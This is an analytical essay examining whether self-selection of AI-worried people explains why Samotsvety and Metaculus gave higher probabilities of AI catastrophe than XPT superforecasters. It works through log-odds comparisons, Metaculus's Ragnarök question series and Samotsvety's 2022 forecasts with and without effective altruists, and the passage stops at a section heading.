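# Do AI-Worried Communities Select Themselves into Forecasts of AI Catastrophe?

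## The gap between forecasting groups and the self-selection explanation

Several groups of forecasters have published probabilities that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe before 2100. Their estimates range from well under 1% to 25%. A common explanation for the higher estimates is that people already worried about AI selected themselves into the groups that produced them, so the numbers mostly reflect who took part. A rival explanation is that the groups with higher estimates are better at forecasting. Telling the two apart requires knowing how each group got its members.

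### The groups and communities

A superforecaster is a person with a top record of accuracy on short-run questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues entered in a forecasting programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* uses the word only for experienced forecasters who were accurate in that project's tournaments. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the available studies, calls it a misconception that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, because the study behind the claim concerned the project's best method of combining forecasts. The review also found surprisingly few studies that compare generalist forecasters with experts.

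The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022.

Metaculus is a website, founded in 2015, where anyone can register and forecast. Users choose which questions to answer and earn points for accuracy, and the site publishes an aggregate of their forecasts.

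Samotsvety is a small, invitation-only team. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started it after forecasting together on the platform INFER, then invited others with strong records, including a few superforecasters.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its main causes include AI risk, global poverty and animal welfare. Many members, though far from all, accept longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority. Threats to human survival look especially important under this view.

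The rationalist community grew up around the website LessWrong. Its members try to reason better by studying probability and cognitive bias, and they were discussing the dangers of advanced AI long before most academics were. The community overlaps with effective altruism, and both encourage people to state their beliefs as probabilities. The self-selection explanation is therefore plausible from the start, since the same social circles lead people towards both forecasting as a hobby and worry about AI.

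### Three forecasts

In September 2022, Samotsvety gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, will take over by 2100. The median superforecaster in the XPT gave a 0.38% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Metaculus's forecast for human extinction from AI by that year was 1.9%, as quoted in a post Hadshar wrote with FRI.

These forecasts answer different questions. An AI takeover could happen without killing anyone. The Metaculus figure refers to an AI failure that cuts the human population by more than 95%, whereas the XPT asked about fewer than 5,000 survivors. With a world population of about 8 billion, a 95% cut would leave 400 million people, 80,000 times the XPT's threshold. Some XPT teams gave the low threshold as a reason for their low forecasts. In the rationales that Hadshar collected, one team pointed out that two million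 people live in the Sahara alone. A forecaster could therefore expect AI to end in disaster and still give a very low answer to the XPT's extinction question. Samotsvety's question also assumed that no other catastrophe comes before sufficiently advanced AI, which raises its forecast slightly.

The forecasts are also old. XPT participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, and the Metaculus figure dates from about the same time. These forecasts are evidence about why the groups disagreed then, but only weak evidence about what the same people would forecast now.

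Differences in wording probably do not account for the whole gap. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary asked how to reconcile the XPT's forecast with Samotsvety's, and was told that the two are hard to compare directly, but that a discrepancy this large suggests a large disagreement even on a shared question. FRI later put the same questions to people it had sorted into sceptics and worried participants. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI were roughly 20 percentage points apart.

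### Measuring the gap in log-odds

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing small probabilities. A move from 0.1% to 1% is a tenfold increase in risk, yet it covers less than one percentage point, and a move from 50% to 51% covers more. Forecasters often use log-odds for this reason. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

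log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 25% has odds of 0.25/0.75, or 1 to 3, and log-odds of ln(1/3) = −1.10. An even chance has log-odds of 0, and less likely events have negative log-odds. Raising the log-odds by 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Samotsvety combined its members' answers by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which is equivalent to averaging their log-odds.

The size of each part of the gap depends on the scale. In percentage points, nearly all of the gap lies between Samotsvety and Metaculus, and Metaculus looks almost identical to the XPT superforecasters. In log-odds, the Metaculus figure is about −3.94 and the XPT figure about −5.57. Samotsvety is 4.5 units above the XPT superforecasters, with 2.8 units between Samotsvety and Metaculus and 1.6 between Metaculus and the XPT, so more than a third of the gap lies between Metaculus and the superforecasters.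 These distances are only rough because the three questions differ, but they help in judging partial explanations. If leaving out the effective altruists lowered Samotsvety's estimate by one unit, affiliation would account for less than a quarter of the distance to the superforecasters.

### How a pool of forecasters can fill with worried people

Self-selection can happen most obviously when people decide whether to join. Someone who thinks AI may be catastrophic has more reason than others to register on a forecasting site or enter a tournament about existential risk. Where organisers advertise also affects who joins. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a call for participants in what became the XPT, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It asked interested readers to begin by answering questions about their views on existential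 risk. Advertising there reaches people who know the subject, but concern about AI is also common among the forum's readers.

Selection can also happen after people have joined, when they choose which questions to answer. Suppose a site has 1,000 users, of whom 100 would put the chance of extinction from AI at 20% and the other 900 would put it at 1%. If everyone answered, the median would be 1%. But if half of the worried users answer and only one in twenty of the others do, there will be 50 worried forecasters and 45 unworried ones, and the median will be 20%. The median rises even though the site's membership and its users' opinions stay the same. So a site whose users are representative on elections or inflation may still produce an unrepresentative forecast on AI.

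Small teams face a different problem because they often recruit through friends. Samotsvety invited most of its members for their track records but added some strong forecasters through social connections, which it says skewed the group somewhat more toward effective altruism. An organiser who looks only for good judgment may still recruit people who share a view of AI, if the good forecasters the organiser knows belong to the same social circles.

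A group's average forecast of catastrophe can rise when sceptics leave, just as it can when worried people join. Sceptics may drop out because they tire of long discussions about AI. Departures can also lower the average, for example if the most worried forecasters give up forecasting to work on AI safety.

Selection can act on arguments as well as people, if a community puts more effort into finding and spreading arguments for AI risk than arguments against it. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, lists this among his reasons for unease about very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He co-founded Samotsvety, so he is not hostile to the subject. An imbalance in the arguments could raise the estimates even of forecasters chosen at random, so changing how forecasters are recruited would not correct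 it.

### Selection, influence and skill

Influence means that membership or study changes someone's beliefs. Someone who joins a team with no opinion about AI, reads a long report on it with the other members, and then puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% has been influenced, whereas someone who already believed 15% when they joined was selected. Both give the same forecast, so researchers cannot tell them apart from a single round of forecasts.

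Surveys of effective altruists have the same problem. *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community* reports that people who have been in the movement longer favor longtermist causes more than the whole sample does. Involvement may have changed their priorities, members with other priorities may have left, or people who joined in earlier years may have been different to begin with. Only data that follow the same people over time could distinguish between these explanations.

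The explanations make different predictions. If selection is responsible, the gap should shrink when we compare people with the same affiliation. Effective altruists in one group should forecast much like effective altruists in another, and people with no ties to the movement should also forecast much like each other across groups. Good forecasters invited without regard to their views on AI should give low probabilities of AI catastrophe.

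Both tests have flaws. Affiliation is only a rough proxy for worry. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that some effective altruists seemed lukewarm about longtermism, and many people who worry about AI have never been to an EA meetup. Removing effective altruists from a group can therefore leave in many members who were already worried. It can also overcorrect. If a forecaster got involved in effective altruism because they had studied AI risk and found the case convincing, excluding them removes the effect of study along with the effect of selection. It helps to record people's affiliation from before they joined the group, as Samotsvety did when it published its 2022 forecasts with and without highly engaged effective altruists. Invitations don't rule out selection either, because people can decline them, and those who accept may be the ones who find the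 topic worthwhile.

If influence explains the gap, estimates should rise with study, including among people who started out unworried. The XPT gives this little support. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either side. They think participants may have been looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. The result counts against the claim that anyone who hears the arguments becomes worried. It is less informative about newcomers who spend years among worried friends, since many XPT participants were specialists who arrived with settled views.

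If the skill explanation is right, more accurate forecasters should give higher estimates whatever their affiliation. Affiliation matters because people who worry about AI tend to follow it closely, which may make them more accurate on questions about AI progress. Accuracy and worry would then be correlated even if accuracy had not caused the worry.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for many decades, so researchers test skill using accuracy on short-run questions instead. Hadshar cautions that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical fields like AI or to distant events. The short-run results so far are mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found parity overall between superforecasters and specialists. The institute's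 *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. This counts against the group with the lowest AI risk estimate, though forecasters can underestimate how fast AI improves without underestimating how dangerous it is.

These explanations can all be true at once. A team could attract worried people, make them somewhat more worried, and also contain better forecasters than its rivals. At best, the evidence can show roughly how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

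### Why selection does not show that an estimate is wrong

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* examines the closely related question of when AI will match human abilities. People who expect this soon are more likely to become AI researchers, and more likely still to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In a dataset of published predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. Selection would produce this gap, but so would greater knowledge among AGI researchers, and AI Impacts concedes that expertise is hard to rule out.

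On the same page, AI Impacts notes that sorting people into groups by their beliefs "does not in itself introduce a bias". If optimists go into one field and pessimists into another, the overall beliefs of the population don't change. Bias arises when one group makes far more than its share of the predictions and a reader takes the average to be the general view. AI Impacts also suggests that the gap between two groups' predictions is roughly the most that selection bias could account for, and that part of the gap should come from the other group, which is more pessimistic because the optimists have left it.

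This second point also applies to the superforecasters. They earned their title on short-run questions, where predicting little change is usually a good strategy. A group chosen for success on such questions may lean towards low probabilities of upheaval for reasons unrelated to AI. So the XPT figure cannot serve as a neutral baseline for comparison with Samotsvety and Metaculus.

Selection weakens the evidence a forecast provides. Suppose recruitment was so lopsided that a group would have produced a high estimate whether AI was dangerous or safe. That estimate would then be no evidence either way, so by Bayes' rule a reader who thought the risk was 5% before seeing it should still think it is 5%. Moving down to the superforecasters' 0.38% would require a separate reason to trust them.

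## Metaculus, where anyone can choose to forecast AI catastrophe

Metaculus users choose both whether to join and which questions to answer, so they can self-select more than forecasters in a tournament or on an invited team. If worried people raise AI forecasts by choosing to take part, the effect should be easiest to find on Metaculus.

### How the Ragnarök questions produce an AI forecast

Metaculus's figure for AI catastrophe comes from a series of questions that opened in October 2018 and takes its name from the end of the world in Norse myth. The series starts with catastrophes of any kind. The user Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asked for the probability that the world's population will fall by at least a tenth within some period of five years. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, forecasters then suppose that such a catastrophe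 has happened and give the probability that an AI failure caused it. Similar questions cover nuclear war, engineered pathogens, climate change and nanotechnology. Finally, forecasters suppose that an AI catastrophe has happened and give the probability that it reduces the population by 95% or more within 25 years, which Tamay calls near-extinction. Multiplying the answers gives the forecasts:

P(AI catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, given a catastrophe)

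P(AI near-extinction) = P(AI catastrophe) × P(95% or more die, given an AI catastrophe)

In about October 2025, Metaculus showed a 35% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, from 413 forecasters. In June 2026, it showed a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if a catastrophe occurred, from 468 forecasters, and a 30% chance of near-extinction given an AI catastrophe, from 329. Multiplying the first two figures gives an 8.75% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and multiplying by the third gives a 2.6% chance of near-extinction. Metaculus uses the same 10% threshold for a catastrophe as the XPT, so its catastrophe forecasts are easier to compare with the tournament's than its near-extinction forecasts are.

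Nobody has to answer all three questions, so the product combines the medians of three different groups. It can be far from what a typical forecaster believes. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and the chance that AI is the cause at 60%, a second says 30% and 10%, and a third says 60% and 30%. Their forecasts of AI catastrophe are 3%, 3% and 18%, with a median of 3%. But the median answer to each question is 30%, so the product of the medians is 9%.

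Metaculus's figures also depend on how users' forecasts are combined. Its Community Prediction has been a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Its Metaculus Prediction has given more weight to users with better records and then pushed the result away from 50%. In June 2022 the forecasts weighted by track record were 3.06% for AI catastrophe and 1.56% for near-extinction. By September 2023 they had risen to 6.16% and 3.39%. The 3.99% and 1.9% that Hadshar quotes for Metaculus fall between these values and probably come from the same method. Other Metaculus figures for AI catastrophe from the same two years are about twice as high, at 6% and 15%. Users with better records may worry less, but pushing a small probability away from 50% also makes it smaller, so the difference can't be attributed to skill alone.

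One later question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), avoids the multiplication and uses the XPT's threshold for extinction. In October 2025 the forecast was 2%, from 76 people. The XPT superforecasters had given 0.38%, so Metaculus was still about 1.7 units higher in log-odds. This suggests that differences in threshold explain little of the gap between Metaculus and the superforecasters. The evidence is weak, though, because the 76 forecasters chose this question themselves and answered two or three years after the XPT.

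### Scott Alexander's comparison

Scott Alexander, a blogger with many rationalist readers, compared Metaculus with the XPT in 2023. In summer 2022, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 30%, and the XPT superforecasters put it at 9%. Alexander suggested in passing that Metaculus's forecast might be higher because the site is especially popular with rationalists who worry about existential risk. He also reported that this forecast had since risen to 38%, and Metaculus's forecast of AI catastrophe from 6% to 15%. He calculated that if the superforecasters had raised their forecasts by the same factors, they would have reached 11% for any catastrophe and 5% for an AI catastrophe. But when FRI went back to a few XPT forecasters in May 2023, most did not want to change their answers.

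Alexander's figures count against the explanation that Metaculus attracted people who worried about AI in particular. If it had, AI should have made up a larger share of its total risk than of the superforecasters' total. In summer 2022, AI accounted for 6 of Metaculus's 30 percentage points, or 20%, while the XPT superforecasters gave 2.13% for AI catastrophe out of a total of 9.05%, or about 24%. These shares are rough, since medians from separate questions do not have to add up. Still, Metaculus was about three times as pessimistic as the superforecasters about global catastrophes in general, including those unrelated to AI. That fits Alexander's guess, which was about worry over existential risk as a whole, better than an explanation based on fear of AI specifically.

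By 2023, AI's share had almost doubled. The rest of the risk stayed at about 23 or 24 percentage points, so nearly all of the increase came from AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two dates, which could have changed existing forecasters' minds or brought in new ones who were already worried.

The forecasts have changed a lot since then. In the table below, the shares for 2022 and 2023 come from dividing Alexander's figures. For the later dates, the figures for AI catastrophe and AI near-extinction come from multiplying Metaculus's forecasts on the separate questions. The June 2026 row reuses the October 2025 forecast for any catastrophe.

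| Date | Any catastrophe | AI is the cause | AI catastrophe | 95% die, given AI catastrophe | AI near-extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 30% | 20% | 6% | – | – |
| 2023 | 38% | 39% | 15% | – | – |
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 11% | 68% | 7.5% |
| October 2025 | 35% | 27% | 9% | 30% | 2.8% |
| June 2026 | 35% | 25% | 9% | 30% | 2.6% |

The largest change was in the forecast of near-extinction given an AI catastrophe, the third question in Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*. It fell from 68% with 226 forecasters in about October 2024 to 30% with 304 a year later. The early forecasters may have been unusually worried and the later ones more typical, but the newcomers would have had to differ sharply from the original group to produce the whole change. A simple median of 30% requires at least 152 of the 304 forecasts to be 30% or lower. Even if all 78 newcomers were that low,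 74 of the original 226 forecasters, or about a third, would have to be as well. That is possible, because the early forecasts had a mean of 60%, below their median, which suggests a tail of low answers. Newcomers also have more influence on a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Alternatively, existing users may have changed their minds, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the totals.

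The forecast of near-extinction from AI fell by nearly two thirds in a year, mostly because of one question with a few hundred respondents. The gap between Metaculus and the XPT was much wider in October 2024 than in 2022 or 2026.

The people who answer these questions also disagree with each other. Metaculus shows each median with a range that covers the middle half of the forecasts. In 2025, the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) showed a median of 28% for AI as the cause of a catastrophe, with a range of 13% to 54%. Tamay's question, on the chance of any catastrophe, had a median of 35% and a range of 10% to 60%. Someone at the bottom of both ranges would put AI catastrophe at 1.3%, below the XPT superforecasters' median, and someone at the top of both would put it at 32%. So the site has plenty of sceptics as well as worried people, and its median depends heavily on how many of each take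 part.

These ranges give a rough limit on how much worry about AI could explain. If everyone in the upper half on the question about AI as the cause took part only because they were worried about AI, removing them would leave a median of about 13%. With the chance of any catastrophe left at 35%, the chance of AI catastrophe would be 4.6%, still about twice the superforecasters' 2.13%. To match the superforecasters, the forecast for catastrophes in general would also have to be lower.

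### Evidence on who uses the site

No one appears to have published a census of the people who answer AI questions on Metaculus, or to have surveyed them on whether they were effective altruists or rationalists, or whether they were worried about AI before they registered. Alexander's guess therefore rests on circumstantial evidence.

A staff member who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as christian invited people there to take Metaculus's first user survey in nearly three years. *ChristianWilliams's Shortform* carried the same invitation on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems safe. When Metaculus reported on a forecaster survey, it led with takeaways about the website, such as demand for multiple-choice questions and a liking for conditional ones. If many respondents came through those two forums, even a survey that asked about affiliation would have had its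 own selection problem.

Metaculus has close ties to both communities. Posts listed on the EA Forum's *Metaculus* page describe a forecasting project with GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular with effective altruists, and a tournament on Chinese AI chips that supports research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Metaculus has also advertised jobs in AI forecasting on the forum. The 2026 edition of Alexander's forecasting contest runs on Metaculus, and some of the readers who come to the site for it presumably stay and answer other questions.

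Metaculus has recruited elsewhere too. It ran a tournament with the University of Virginia and the Virginia Department of Health to help public health officials plan for COVID-19, and a follow-up offered $20,000 in prizes. People who joined for these tournaments had no particular reason to worry about AI, but also none to go on to the Ragnarök questions.

Ties of this sort make Alexander's guess plausible, but they don't show much about how large the effect is. A grant from an effective altruist funder wouldn't either, because it would show that the funder finds the site useful, while the site's forecasters could still come from anywhere. It would be more informative if Metaculus released figures on which websites its AI forecasters came from.

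The Ragnarök questions attract only some of the Metaculus users interested in AI. In June 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when the first general AI system would appear, four times as many as had forecast whether AI would cause a global catastrophe. Those who skipped the catastrophe question may have been less worried and found it uninteresting, but they may also have disliked a question that won't resolve for decades, or never have seen it. Metaculus could at least check whether people who answered both questions expected AGI sooner than people who answered only the first.

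### Lifland's opposite complaint

Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's founders, gives little weight to Metaculus's AI forecasts because he thinks the forecasters engage too little with the subject. He argues that the site's incentives reward people for making very shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting on AI there had done work equivalent to reading Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He also objected that Metaculus takes forecasts from anyone with an account rather than from a select group of strong performers.

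Weighting forecasters by their records was supposed to help with this second problem, but Lifland pointed out that it had made little difference. On yes-or-no questions, the weighted forecast had a log score of 0.438 at resolution, compared with 0.426 for the ordinary community forecast (higher is better). Averaged over the whole life of each question, the scores were 0.280 and 0.261.

The incentives are even weaker on questions about 2100. A Metaculus user joked that the best strategy on an extinction question is to give the lowest probability allowed, since nobody will be around to lose points if humanity dies out. Following this strategy would bias the forecasts downwards, while attracting worried people would bias them upwards. But hardly anyone can expect to collect the points anyway. One estimate gave about a one in 10,000 chance that a given user will be alive in 2100 and still care,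 and that Metaculus will still exist. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh a reward that unlikely. Users also have little reason to spend a week reading about AI before they forecast, which supports Lifland's complaint.

Lifland's 20%, like Alexander's guess, was not based on a survey, and he was defending a rival team's forecasts. It is also unclear whether more reading would have brought Metaculus close to that team. Carlsmith's report breaks the danger into steps and multiplies their probabilities. According to Hadshar, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. His deadline is earlier and his outcome is broader than near-extinction, but on a log-odds scale 5% is closer to Metaculus's 1.9% than to Samotsvety's 25%. A forecaster who read the report and adopted its conclusion would have moved only part of the way to Samotsvety's forecast.

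The two guesses are compatible. Metaculus could attract people who are more worried than average but haven't studied the arguments in detail. Selection would then raise the forecast, and if Lifland is right that serious study makes people more worried, shallow engagement might lower it.

### An open site with a low forecast

In 2022, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of near-extinction from AI at about 2%, while the invited team put the chance of an AI takeover at 25%. If letting worried people volunteer were enough to produce a very high forecast, the Metaculus forecast should have been very high, and higher than the invited team's.

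Part of the difference arises because the forecasts are about different outcomes. AI catastrophe has a lower threshold, so it may be a fairer comparison with a takeover. The 6% that Alexander reported for summer 2022 is 1.7 units below Samotsvety's forecast in log-odds, compared with 2.8 for the 1.9% figure. The gap is still large, and it could be larger if both groups answered the same question, since some takeovers would kill fewer than 10% of people and some AI catastrophes would not involve a takeover.

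The comparison rules out the assumption that a group's forecast rises with how freely its members can choose to take part. Selection may still explain some of the gap between Metaculus and the XPT superforecasters. It could also explain the gap between Samotsvety and Metaculus, but only through whom Samotsvety invited, and the team did find some of its members through social connections.

### Research on which questions forecasters choose

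Some research has looked directly at how forecasters choose questions, but with a different aim. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) examined whether good and bad forecasters choose different questions, and whether their choices could help identify the good ones. Forecasters are usually judged by a measure such as the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. Such measures ignore skipped questions, so someone who answers only easy questions can score better than a more skilled person who takes on hard ones.

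An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, dealt with differences in question difficulty using a method from educational testing. An item response model uses everyone's answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each person's ability together. The paper applied such models to a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The 2017 study extended a model of forecasts to include which questions each person had chosen, then compared it with a simpler version. Merkle and colleagues found that good forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad ones, and that these choices added information about ability beyond the forecasts themselves.

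Lifland sees forecasting on a large number of questions as a sign of shallow work, but in the study, people who answered more questions tended to be better forecasters. Both could be true, because users who answer many questions may be more able in general and still spend only a few minutes on each question about AI.

If the result holds on Metaculus, its most active users will be better forecasters than the rest, and they will be overrepresented on most questions. Self-selection would then make the forecasters on a question more skilled, whether or not it also made them more worried. But the study does not show whether people choose questions out of concern, or whether people who do so give higher probabilities than those who skip the questions. Answering many questions is also different from preferring questions about AI. The result therefore does not show whether worried users raise the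 Ragnarök forecasts, or by how much.

Random assignment would give a more direct answer. The Good Judgment Project used it to compare prediction markets with polls that asked for probabilities, because people who choose to trade in a market may be more interested or more skilled than people who answer a poll. Metaculus could draw a random sample of its active users, pay them to answer the Ragnarök questions, and compare their median with that of the people who answered unprompted. The difference would measure how much users' choice of questions affects the median, but not how much Metaculus users as a whole differ from everyone else.

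## Samotsvety's 2022 forecasts with and without highly engaged effective altruists

Samotsvety's founders chose who could join, so people worried about AI could not raise its forecast just by registering, as they could on Metaculus. The founders could still have invited such people. When Eli Lifland published the team's AI forecasts, he included a second set that left out everyone who had been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining, which makes it possible to check how much this mattered.

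### How the team found its members

Lifland explains in Samotsvety (2022) that the founders looked for sensible comments as well as strong records of accuracy when inviting members. Most of the people they invited had forecast on Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the company that certifies superforecasters, and a few on INFER or Metaculus. Others came through social connections, which Lifland thought made the team "a bit more EA-skewed".

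Anyone can check a record of accuracy, but judging which comments are sensible is subjective, and founders who took AI risk seriously may have preferred comments that reflected that view. Lifland doesn't seem to have known what the members thought about AI, though. When the team discussed Carlsmith's report, he expected "tons of skepticism", but almost everyone seemed to put at least a 5% chance on power-seeking AI disempowering humanity by 2070, and many at least 10%. Someone who had picked members for their worry about AI would not have expected that skepticism, but the founders could still have selected worried people by accident.

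Eleven members answered Lifland's survey in 2022, and six of them had been highly engaged effective altruists before they joined. That is a large share for such a small movement, so recruitment favoured effective altruists, whether or not the founders intended it. It is not yet clear how much this raised the forecasts.

Members also chose whether to take part in each exercise. In updating its forecasts of when AGI would arrive, Samotsvety (2023) warned that members who found AI important or interesting "could have self-selected into the discussion". The same could have happened in 2022, since mostly the same people took part both times.

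Most of the team had read Carlsmith's report before the survey, though some who were short of time may have only skimmed it or watched the presentation. They discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. About five of the forecasters also had some expertise in AI. Lifland, for example, had researched the robustness of AI systems as an undergraduate and then worked at Ought, an organisation that applied AI to reasoning. The survey therefore recorded the forecasters' beliefs after they had studied the subject together. Without their earlier forecasts, we can't tell how much the reading changed their minds.

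### The questions and the aggregates

Peter Wildeford asked two of the five questions after reading Lifland's review of *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's book on longtermism. He wanted the team's forecasts of AI takeover and of when powerful AI would arrive. The FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then a major funder of effective altruist projects, asked the other three.

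Wildeford's request led to one question about misaligned AI takeover and another about transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Both were conditional on no other catastrophe happening first. For the takeover question, "first" meant before "APS" AI, Carlsmith's term for systems that have advanced abilities, can plan, and understand their strategic situation.

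The FTX Foundation's questions had no such assumption. The foundation defined AGI by its effects, as AI that transforms the world about as profoundly as cheap AI able to replace all human labour would. One question was how likely an existential catastrophe from AI would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Such a catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and forecasters could count any that AI caused, even without a takeover.

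To combine the answers to each question, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Suppose five people answer 4%, 8%, 14%, 24% and 50%. Dropping the 4% and the 50% leaves odds of 0.087, 0.163 and 0.316. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives 0.165, which is a probability of 14%. An ordinary average of all five would be 20%, mostly because of the 50% answer.

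The ranges in the table cover all eleven forecasters, including the forecasts that Lifland dropped. The last column gives the change in log-odds from the whole team to the five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism.

| Question | All 11 | The 5 not highly engaged before joining | Range | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% | −0.72 |
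| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% | −0.72 |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% | +0.37 |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% | −0.29 |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% | +0.21 |

### Disagreement about danger

Leaving out the highly engaged effective altruists lowers each forecast of disaster by 0.72 units. The forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive change by at most half as much, and in different directions. The five remaining members thought AGI within 20 years was somewhat less likely than the whole team did, but AGI or transformative AI by 2100 slightly more likely.

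The five gave transformative AI a slightly higher probability than the whole team did (86% against 81%), so doubt about whether AI would become powerful does not explain their lower forecast for takeover (14% against 25%). Dividing the takeover forecast by the transformative AI forecast gives a rough idea of how dangerous each group thought such AI would be. The result is about 31% for the whole team and 16% for the five, which suggests that the five thought transformative AI about half as dangerous. The division is crude because the two questions exclude slightly different catastrophes and because no one on the team necessarily held both aggregate views.

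The team's effective altruists differed from the others mainly in expecting AGI to go worse. This narrows down what the invitations could have selected for, because if the team had filled up with people who were simply excited about AI, one would expect its effective altruists to forecast AGI much more confidently than the others. Either selection into the movement or influence within it could explain the difference. Lifland counted only people who were highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined the team, so any influence on these six could have begun well before Samotsvety existed.

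### How much of the gap affiliation explains

The XPT superforecasters' 2.13% forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is a better comparison for the team's takeover forecast than their extinction forecast is. In log-odds, the forecasts are −1.10 for the whole team, −1.82 for the five less engaged members and −3.83 for the superforecasters. Leaving out the highly engaged effective altruists narrows the 2.73-unit gap between the team and the superforecasters by 0.72, or 26%.

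The published forecasts are rounded to whole percentages, and rounding alone could put the true share anywhere from 24% to 29%. The choice of scale matters much more. In percentage points, the drop from 25% to 14% closes 11 of the 23 points between the team and the superforecasters, or nearly half. Someone who plans to multiply the probability by the number of lives at stake might reasonably prefer percentage points, although log-odds better reflect how strongly the groups disagree.

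After the adjustment, the five still give odds of takeover about 7.5 times the superforecasters' odds of catastrophe. Their forecasts are also well above those of Metaculus users, who put AI catastrophe at 6% that summer. If affiliation with effective altruism explained the whole gap, these five, who were not highly engaged in the movement, should have given forecasts similar to those of uninvolved people recruited elsewhere, but theirs were higher.

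Some of the remaining difference comes from the two groups answering different questions, since a takeover might leave most people alive. To agree fully with the superforecasters on catastrophe, the five would have to believe that only about 15% of takeovers would kill a tenth of humanity within five years (2.13% divided by 14%). They would also have to think AI had almost no chance of killing that many people without taking over. Someone could hold both beliefs, but that would be unusual. If the five thought half of takeovers would be that deadly, their forecast of catastrophe would be at least 7%, more than three times the superforecasters' figure.

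Lifland would probably explain much of the rest by skill and effort. When he ranked AI risk forecasts by how much weight he gave them, he put his team's aggregates above those of superforecasters. He admitted he was biased but said he was fairly confident from personal experience. The team has a strong record, although Samotsvety notes that it comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year. Alternatively, the five may have already been worried about AI without being effective altruists. Lifland did not separate out rationalists, for example, or ask what members had thought about AI before joining.

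### What the six engaged members probably forecast

Lifland did not publish an aggregate for the six highly engaged members, but the other two aggregates imply one. If nobody's forecast had been dropped, the log-odds for all eleven would be the average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

11 × (−1.10) = 5 × (−1.82) + 6 × L

Solving for L gives −0.50, or a probability of about 38%. The six would then have given odds about 3.7 times as high as the other five did. The same calculation for existential catastrophe conditional on AGI arriving by 2070 gives about 53% for the six and 23% for the five, again an odds ratio of about 3.7.

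That is a large disagreement between people who had read the same report and joined the same discussions. The difference is only 0.72 units in the comparison above because the team's aggregate already includes the five. Affiliation would matter more for a team made up entirely of forecasters like the six. Going from 38% to 14% would close 1.3 of the 3.3 units between that team and the XPT superforecasters, or about 40%, so most of the gap would remain.

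The calculation ignores the highest and lowest forecasts, which Lifland dropped. For the full team, the range shows that these were 3% and 91.5%, and including them raises the takeover forecast only from 25% to 27%. Including them for the five could change the result a great deal, but their highest and lowest forecasts are unpublished.

Suppose, as an invented example, that five of the six highly engaged members said 37% and four of the other five members said 14%. Of the remaining two people, one in each group, one gave the team's lowest forecast, 3%, and the other gave its highest, 91.5%. If the engaged member gave the highest, the averages including these two forecasts are 49% for the six and 10% for the five, and the odds differ by a factor of eight. If the engaged member gave the lowest, the averages are 26% and 27%, and the difference almost disappears. Lifland's method produces 25%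 and 14% in both cases. Typical members of the two groups disagree either way in this example, but the factor of 3.7 depends on which group each of the two outliers belongs to.

### Five forecasters

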